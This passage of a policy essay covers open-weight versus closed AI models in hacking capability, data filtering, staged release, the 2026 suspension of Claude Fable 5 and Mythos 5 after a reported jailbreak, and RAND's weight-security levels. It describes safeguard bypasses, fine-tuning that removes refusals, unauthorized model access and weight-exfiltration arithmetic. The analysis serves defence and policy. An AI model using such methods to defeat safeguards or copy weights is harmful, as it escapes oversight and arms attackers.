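An open-weight model can also trail by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best closed model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated from another index that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

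Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also trails the top American models in hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it in July 2026 on ExploitBench. This benchmark measures whether a model can build a working attack from a given software flaw, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that it uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 to become the best open model on the test. However, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Converting that gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored about 32%.

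### How other controls expire

Even if an attacker cannot get round a closed model's safeguards, they keep a capability out of the attacker's hands only until someone publishes an open model that is equally good at the same task. The attacker can then download the open model and remove its refusals. Laboratory security also loses its value then, because someone who steals the closed model's weights gets little that was not already free. Compute oversight lasts longer, since anyone who downloads a very large model still needs chips to run it.

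Claude Opus 4.6 provides an example with real dates. Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026, and GLM-5.2 equalled it on AISI's narrow tasks in June. Assume that:

- the narrow tasks measure what a hacker actually needs;
- nobody stole Opus 4.6 or found a reliable way round its safeguards;
- no other open model reached the same level earlier;
- the hacker can afford to run GLM-5.2.

Anthropic's safeguards then denied the hacker this level of help for about four months. More generally, if open models take L months to match a closed model, a control that the developer adds s months after release is useful for L − s months. A better classifier that Anthropic introduced in early May would have denied the hacker this help for only about one month.

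This result depends on what the hacker needs and knows. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 on the 32-step range, so if the hacker wants a model that can run a long attack unaided, the safeguards on Opus 4.6 still had some effect after June. If the hacker already knew a jailbreak in March, the safeguards delayed them by much less than four months.

Projecting the gap forward is riskier. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. If open models trail by four to seven months, they would catch up with those two between August and November 2026, but Kimi K3's score in July makes August look too early.

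Controls on closed models are still useful even though open-weight models eventually catch up. By the time open-weight models reach a given level of capability, the developer usually has a better closed model to protect, so defenders keep a lead of several months. AISI calls this preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get the same capabilities without safeguards. A software company that ships a fix in two weeks can do a lot in four months, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years can do much less.

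The length of the lead depends on how fast open developers improve, with or without copying closed models, and on whether they choose to publish the models they build. If more of them withhold their best weights, as Alibaba did in November, safeguards on closed models will last longer.

### What is lost when open developers wait

Anyone who wants the other controls to last therefore has a reason to slow open releases. But delays would also affect people who use open models for good purposes, including defence. Like the signatories of Microsoft's letter, Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, and it mentions old, neglected systems, as The Indian Express reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

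The prices in AISI's test support this argument. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. At those prices, a small organisation could afford to check a lot of old code, but an attacker could also afford to try many more targets.

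Without open weights, researchers would lose access that an API can't easily replace. AISI's Model Transparency team does safety work that requires the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Open weights also let outsiders test a developer's claims without asking permission, and the developer can't quietly change the model between tests, as it can with a hosted service.

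The economic case is harder to quantify. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national output in the long run. Neither figure is about model weights. Open-source software is comparable in some ways, because small firms can build on it, as they can on open weights, without negotiating with a supplier. But training a large model costs far more than most open-source projects, and companies may stop releasing the models they train. The code-sharing site GitHub had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before. That is better evidence that people want to build with such tools, though it doesn't show how much each project is worth.

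Casper and colleagues conclude that a good future will need both open and closed models. Some open models might enable serious misuse even with safeguards, while some closed ones might concentrate a great deal of power in their owners' hands. Their main concern is that developers have few technical tools to make the choice between the two less stark. They list 16 unsolved problems, from filtering training data to tracing models after release.

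### Filtering the training data

In the best-known experiment on filtering, O'Brien and colleagues from AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. The filtered models did hardly better than chance on questions about dangerous biology and kept their general abilities, according to *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer on biosecurity. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of documents on the subject, and the models still did much worse than an unfiltered model. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

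A major weakness of filtering is that the model can still use dangerous information it is given, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. The researchers tried adding circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful material. This helped, but no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. A model that lacks knowledge of biology might be bad at finding the right documents, as a person without that knowledge would be, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

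There are other reasons for caution about filtering training data. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Larger models learn more from each document, so they may need stricter filtering, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. Even thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence ten times as strong as its rivals can still be cheap to defeat. Attackers might find it harder to get suitable training documents than to pay for the computation.

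Moonshot has since removed data related to hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026. It filtered both the training text and the exercises used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express reports that the filtered model still beat its predecessor. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no outsider could check the numbers until the weights were released, which Moonshot promised for 4 November.

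Maier also infers that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could filter only the data it added to a model already trained on the earlier data. O'Brien and colleagues got their result by filtering from the start, so we can't judge from Moonshot's modest reduction how well that approach would work for hacking.

Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" is also weaker than it sounds. The most capable hacking models are closed and have safeguards, so an open model that only matched them would meet this aim and could still give every attacker the same capability without the safeguards. A stricter test would compare the model with the best existing open model. K3.1 Pro probably did add some capability by that standard, since it was better at hacking than Kimi K3.

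Still, limiting one capability burdens everyone less than withholding a whole model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends this general approach. Developers and regulators would evaluate and control specific dangerous capabilities and leave the rest of the model open.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers who can't afford to retrain a model from scratch want other ways to make its safeguards hard to remove. Researchers have tried many methods, including training the model against simulated attacks and "unlearning", or training it to forget a subject. They often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. But when other teams attacked the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, according to Casper and colleagues.

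A defender has to choose which attacks to train against, so an attacker can try a different one. Methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which would also put off legitimate users. Some researchers have proposed teaching models false information about dangerous procedures instead, but models do not reliably apply it to related questions.

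### Attacking a model before releasing it

Since users can retrain an open model, a developer that tests only the version it plans to publish will underestimate the risk. It can instead fine-tune a copy to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker would. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks filtering and audits with full access to the weights as the two most important techniques for open models.

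OpenAI tested gpt-oss with hostile fine-tuning before releasing it in 2025. As far as Casper and colleagues know, it is the only frontier open model whose developer has reported such a test before release. They read the documentation of the ten most downloaded families of open language models from January to October 2025. Six mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety, if only in a sentence, and only gpt-oss reported hostile fine-tuning. None mentioned safeguards designed to resist tampering, staged release or methods for tracing copies. Some developers may have used techniques they did not document, but outsiders cannot judge those.

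A hostile test gives a lower limit on the danger, because someone else may find a better attack. Most researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, but attackers can also delete parts of the network, merge it with another model, or reduce the precision of its weights. A safeguard that survives one method may fail against another. The choice of training examples alone can greatly change the result. OpenAI's test is therefore evidence of what a competent attacker could do in August 2025, but it does not prove what later attackers can do.

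### Release in stages

A developer can also offer a model through an API first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart reported on 23 July that the model's safeguards did not block attacks on software. Moonshot had announced that it would release the weights at the end of the month, so the delay did produce a warning, but it left about a week to act, which is very little time. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot planned to release the weights eleven days after opening API access.

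Some proposed methods would release weights that users could run only with the developer's help. In split deployment, the developer publishes most of the network's layers and keeps the others on its own server. This slows every answer, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Researchers do not know how large the hidden part of a frontier model would have to be. Another idea is to publish the weights in encrypted form and let only the developer prepare inputs for them. Existing software can do this only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while the largest open models have trillions.

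Özcan and colleagues propose making staged release a general rule. A developer would open a model in tiers, and each step would require a rigorous risk assessment and credible evidence that the developer can keep the risk down. They argue that waiting for proof of harm could be a serious mistake. Their proposal seems a sensible default for a model that is well ahead of other open models. But no technique described so far would provide strong evidence of safety against a determined attacker, so a model with the most dangerous capabilities might never reach the last tier.

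The rule also works only if several developers follow it. As Özcan and colleagues note, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If the leading open developer waits three months, but the runner-up is one month behind and doesn't wait, attackers are delayed by only one month.

### Monitoring by hosting sites

Most people get open models from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face, which hosts more than 200,000 models for generating text. These sites can refuse a model, remove it or check who downloads it. But users have uploaded thousands of models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report that hosting sites struggle to find and remove models that break the sites' rules.

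It would help if a site could automatically recognise modified copies of a dangerous model. Researchers can compare the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other. Each comparison takes little compute, but mapping a site the size of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of them, and the method does not yet work well for models that mix several ancestors. Developers can also hide a watermark in the weights. However, tests have found that watermarks meant to show which model wrote a text can become undetectable after ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning or storing the weights at lower precision, so an attacker might remove one unintentionally.

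Removing a model leaves existing copies in circulation, but AISI thinks that stopping downloads can slow its spread. It also suggests that the developer offer a safer replacement so that the old version falls out of use. Ordinary users have good reason to switch to a newer and better model, but this gives an attacker no reason to abandon an old copy that still works.

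## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released the closed models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, it switched both off for every customer after the US Commerce Department ordered it to deny the models to foreign nationals. It could do this because it had kept the weights on servers it controlled. The order was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

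Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and used classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safety therefore depended on the safeguards that kept its users from accessing those abilities.

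The US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. AISI found a narrower jailbreak within hours, SC Media reports, but it did not get the model to complete long attacks.

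At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, with immediate effect, to obtain an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

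### Two accounts of the bypass

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious this was and how the company responded.

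David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic told the channel that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

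Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for the researchers. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration. If this is right, the marginal risk from what the researchers obtained was close to zero.

Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product while it badly wanted the order lifted. The comparison also covers only what the researchers obtained, while officials had reason to worry about what a more persistent attacker might get. But the government has given the public much less evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed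 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that outsiders had gained access to everything Mythos can do. Anthropic has the better evidence on how severe the bypass was, but there are only the two sides' conflicting accounts of whether it dismissed the first warning.

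Some observers suspected that the suspension was retaliation. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic.

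### A private letter with immediate force

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first, and the company faces criminal and civil penalties if it ignores the letter. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters concerned particular customers, while Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world.

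The breadth of the licence requirement fits badly with its legal grounds. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) confirms that this was the stated fear. But the requirement also covered ordinary users with no link to military intelligence, and the regulation had never before supported a worldwide licence requirement.

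His other legal basis was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the section requires. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not need one.

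### Does answering a prompt export anything?

The order also depended on the claim that a company exports a model when a foreigner uses it through an API. Neither the 2025 weight rule nor China's draft makes this claim. Export law does cover some transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in Texas, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The dispute is about what, if anything, Anthropic releases when its model answers a question.

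Rozenshtein considers the model weights the cleanest fit, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. A model's answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. That would justify blocking such answers, but not answers unrelated to any controlled item. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

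The order makes sense only if it is read as controlling access itself, which is the reading with the least support in earlier practice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS did not already have it.

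The government's best argument would be that access lets a foreign laboratory gradually extract the technology by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

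The essay mentions another defence, that the regulations exempt software already widely disseminated. This would be awkward for the government in the case of Fable 5, because if giving someone access to a model releases it, Anthropic had arguably released Fable 5 to the whole world three days before the letter. The argument would not work for Mythos 5, because only selected partners had access to it.

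No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane. The department withdrew the order without conceding the point, so it could make the same claim about a later model.

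### What replaced the ban

Anthropic's engineers and executives met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, but Anthropic has described CAISI's verdict without giving any figures from those tests.

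Anthropic also made four undertakings to the government:

- to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share the new safeguards for independent testing;
- to provide staff and computing capacity for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

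Lutnick's account broadly matches this. In his letter of 30 June he based the withdrawal of the licence requirement on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that the department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review, in which developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Developers are nonetheless under pressure to take part, since Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools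 to limit a model's spread if they did not.

### How good was the exchange?

The ban restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is hostile. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a British hospital. The monitoring that replaced it uses classifiers to check what users ask for, which is a better indicator of danger, and can also draw on an account's recent activity. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

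An attacker who can keep trying may still get past a classifier with a 99% success rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. They would also set off about 99 alarms, so the classifier works much better if somebody responds by closing the account. The 99% figure applies only to one known technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others.

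It is unclear whether the ban was needed to get this result. Anthropic could have trained the classifier while Fable 5 was still running, or taken down Fable 5 alone. The order also shut down Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned Fable 5, and only selected partners had access to Mythos 5. But Anthropic was losing customers because of the order when it made its commitments, and it might have promised less without the order.

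*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends a standing process to replace this kind of improvisation. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and judge how widely it works, how long a task it can sustain, how dangerous the results are and how many people could use it. Depending on the findings, officials could ask for a patch, require users to verify their identity, or, in the worst case, cut off public access.

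Anthropic has drafted its own severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if it takes an attacker no further than existing tools. Amazon's finding would probably have scored 0, based on Anthropic's account of it. Here too, the baseline changes with the tools available, which is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first but would hide a slow rise in total risk. The company that sells the model also should not be the only one scoring jailbreaks, and CNAS's proposal to have the government repeat the test would help.

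### Approved users only

A developer can restrict a model to organisations it has approved, as a middle option between a ban and general release. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, in which companies that maintain critical infrastructure used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their systems. In June, it gave Mythos 5 to partners in the same programme.

Approving individual users helps separate legitimate requests from malicious ones when classifiers can't. A security tester hired by a bank to break into its network may ask a model for exactly the same help as a criminal, and only the tester's identity and authorisation distinguish the two. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 therefore aim to block such requests from everyone until the company has better ways to limit this help to users it knows are legitimate.

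After 26 June, Anthropic no longer chose the users alone. Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations to his letter, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change it "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for the rest of its American and foreign partners.

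Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day as the letter, also to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step and released the model more widely in July. In September, it restricted particular functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities, while the version on general release refuses advanced hacking requests.

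| Arrangement | Who can use the model | How a hostile user might get in | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on foreign nationals | US citizens and permanent residents | An American accomplice or false papers | Foreign users; in practice, everyone |
| Approved organisations | Staff of the organisations on the list | An insider or a contractor's access | Everyone left off the list |
| General release with monitoring | Anyone with an account | A new jailbreak | Users whose harmless requests the classifiers block |

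The best evidence on whether limiting a model to approved users keeps others out comes from Mythos Preview, and it is discouraging. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that a handful of people from a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced the restricted programme. They used the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported two days after the story broke that the group had been using the model continuously and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating.

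Bloomberg based its story on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and it found no sign that the group had used the model for attacks. The group could use the model but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But if a few hobbyists with a contractor's access could get in on the first day, a foreign intelligence agency presumably could too. A list of approved organisations can keep casual misusers away, but its protection against anyone more determined depends on the least careful company with a login.

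### Eighteen days without service

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. All of them lost access to it for about 18 days, though they could still use the company's older models. Nobody seems to have estimated the total cost of the suspension.

Security specialists objected most strongly. More than 120 professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement by security researchers who helped draft that letter, argues that attackers now exploit software flaws sooner after they are reported, and that many independent developers rely on AI coding tools to keep up. Many of those developers are not American, but Americans run their software, so flaws they don't fix leave American systems exposed.

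The argument is sound, but Anthropic's own tests suggest the suspension did limited damage. If older models could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found, defenders could use those models for much of their routine work. The partners who had Mythos 5 probably lost more, since Anthropic considers its abilities unique. Approved partners were without it for two weeks, and others for longer.

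Some of the harm continued after the order ended. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though it gives no rate. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that coding tasks and basic biology questions were being blocked. The article adds that governments that watched Washington switch off a leading model now have a strong reason to build their own or find another supplier.

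Most of these costs arose because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A provider may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these shows citizenship or immigration status. The order barred foreigners in the United States, such as an engineer in Texas on a temporary visa, but allowed Americans travelling abroad. Many accounts also belong to companies, whose staff come from many countries and whose software sends requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that such companies might have to control every internal tool and automated agent that could give a foreign employee even indirect access to the model.

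Anthropic could in principle collect passports and residence papers from every user, given enough time. This would burden honest users heavily but barely hinder a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit an American or forge the papers. When Lutnick readmitted the approved organisations on 26 June, he dropped the nationality test for them, so their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 too.

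## RAND's five security levels and what each demands of a laboratory

A provider can withdraw a hosted model only while nobody else has its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) set out the scale usually used to describe how well a laboratory prevents theft. A laboratory at any of its five levels, SL1 to SL5, should withstand the matching class of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of leading states (OC5). In 2026 a group of security specialists drafted a standard for SL5, and RAND extended the scale from weights to research methods.

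### How RAND found and rated 38 attacks

RAND's team collected possible attacks from published work and from the experts it interviewed, then listed those for which it could find a real case. It also listed attacks that several experts said had happened in secret, and some newer ones, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought likely.

Real attacks have taken many different routes. Thieves reached the financial data of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target through its heating and ventilation system. Malware entered US Defense Department networks in 2008 from a USB device found in a car park. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought a Swiss maker of cipher machines and read other countries' secrets for decades. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Good encryption, for example, doesn't help if a researcher has left a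 second copy of the weights on an unprotected server.

The team then scored how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The experts commented on draft scores and argued about them in workshops, but most gave feedback on only a minority of the attacks. RAND calls the final scores a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than averages.

These scores estimate whether one operation by the most capable attacker in a class would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker a step closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The scores therefore can't be combined into a probability that someone will steal a particular model, and they understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying.

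RAND's list is good evidence that the attacks are possible, since most have happened somewhere. The scores are informed opinion. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked for leading AI companies, and only two specialised in insider threats, though the experts generally agreed that these were a major risk. RAND gives the number of attacks that only states can carry out as eight in its main text and about a dozen in its summary.

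The link between the measures and the levels is weaker still. RAND first assigned each measure to the lowest level at which attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it blocks, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Nobody has shown by experiment that a laboratory with every SL4 measure would withstand an OC4 operation. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says the lists are a rough guide, not a standard.

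### What each level adds

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. From SL3 up, RAND also asks for independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Security team | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Possibly one person | No set number |
| SL2 | Professional hackers working alone (OC2) | Qualified staff on call at all hours | No set number |
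| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more | Two |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states (OC4) | About 100, at least ten of whom have dealt with state attackers | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by leading states (OC5) | At least as for SL4 | Eight |

At **SL1**, a laboratory takes the precautions any competent company would. It encrypts the weights, limits and logs access to them, requires a second factor at login, and relies on an ordinary cloud provider's guards and locks. RAND considers this enough to stop only the most trivial attackers.

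**SL2** mostly requires basic security measures throughout the laboratory. The weights stay on servers and never go onto a laptop, and staff log in with physical security keys. The laboratory either blocks copies of the weights that break its rules or regularly searches its network for them, and an outside firm tries to break in. These measures don't address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to laboratories at this level.

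**SL3** protects the weights from the laboratory's own staff, and so also from a hacker who has taken over an employee's computer. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorised researchers can't simply read or copy the files. RAND suggests three ways for them to work:

- through an interface that the security team has certified, such as one that accepts text and returns text;
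- on a server that runs any code they like but sends back very little data;
- on an isolated computer, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Certifying an interface is hard because even a function that returns one weight at a time lets an employee copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. Many popular tools for debugging models or studying their internal workings fail certification because they give full access to the weights.

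RAND would let at most 100 people use the restricted server, 50 use the isolated computer and 20 make copies of the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy, and at least two would have to approve any change to sensitive code. Staff with access would go through extensive screening every six months. The company would also hire an elite team to attack its systems and give the team an employee's login, to see how far a malicious insider could get. Some experts said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

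**SL4** is based on the assumption that attackers know many software flaws that nobody else has found, so the most important protections have to be in hardware. The weights are kept on physically separate machines, which communicate with the outside only through simple, specialised chips that cannot run arbitrary code. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who takes over two employees' accounts at night can't propose and approve a change before anyone notices. The security team can veto product decisions, and the company vets its investors.

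SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a sealed part of a chip decrypts the weights and runs only approved code, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against physical tampering. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service could not meet the SL4 requirements.

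At **SL5**, a laboratory would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, or inside tamper-proof devices that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot release its weights. Banks and certificate authorities already protect cryptographic keys with similar devices, called hardware security modules, but RAND knew of none built for AI models. The laboratory would also post armed guards, let nobody work on the system alone, and inspect its equipment for tampering about once a week. Losing the key to a set of weights would mean losing the weights, because any method for recovering the key could also be used to steal it.

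### How long it takes and what it costs

Nevo and colleagues thought a company that prioritised security could carry out most of their urgent recommendations within about a year. These include gathering the weights in a few places, giving fewer people access, hardening the interfaces and setting up an insider threat programme. Confidential computing would be harder. They estimated that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take about five years, and said that in 2024 nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from such attackers.

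A developer may therefore learn that a model is dangerous years before it can protect the model adequately. RAND advises companies that need a high security level soon to start the slowest measures immediately, while they are still completing the lower levels.

RAND describes the burden on laboratories mainly in terms of staff and lost productivity. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay by the study's lead author, Nevo, estimates that full-scale data centres at SL5, the top level, would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo proposes that the US government own these centres and run them with private partners, as it does with its national laboratories. Smaller pilot sites would come first. They would run finished models but not train large ones, and could take in a model found after training to be dangerous.

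His figure is a rough estimate without a breakdown, and it covers whole data centres. A company would spend much of this money on computing capacity anyway, so the extra cost of security should be lower. Even so, a defender might spend far more than the $1 billion that RAND allows for the largest single attack.

### Limits on outgoing data

Large models have one natural protection, which is that their weights take up far more space than the answers they produce. If a laboratory limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, a thief who gets in still needs a long time to get the files out. The time is

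t = N × b × f / R,

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes per parameter, f is the fraction of the weights the thief needs, and R is the rate at which data can leave.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At 10 megabits a second, slower than most home internet connections, a thief could copy it in about nine days. If outbound data were limited to one gigabyte a day, the copy would take 1,000 days.

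The thief may not need the full terabyte. Engineers can store each weight in four bits instead of eight, which halves the file, often with little loss of performance. In a mixture-of-experts model, a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises laboratories to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1,000 GB) | Four-bit copy (500 GB) | RAND's cautious assumption (100 GB) |
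|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 22 hours |
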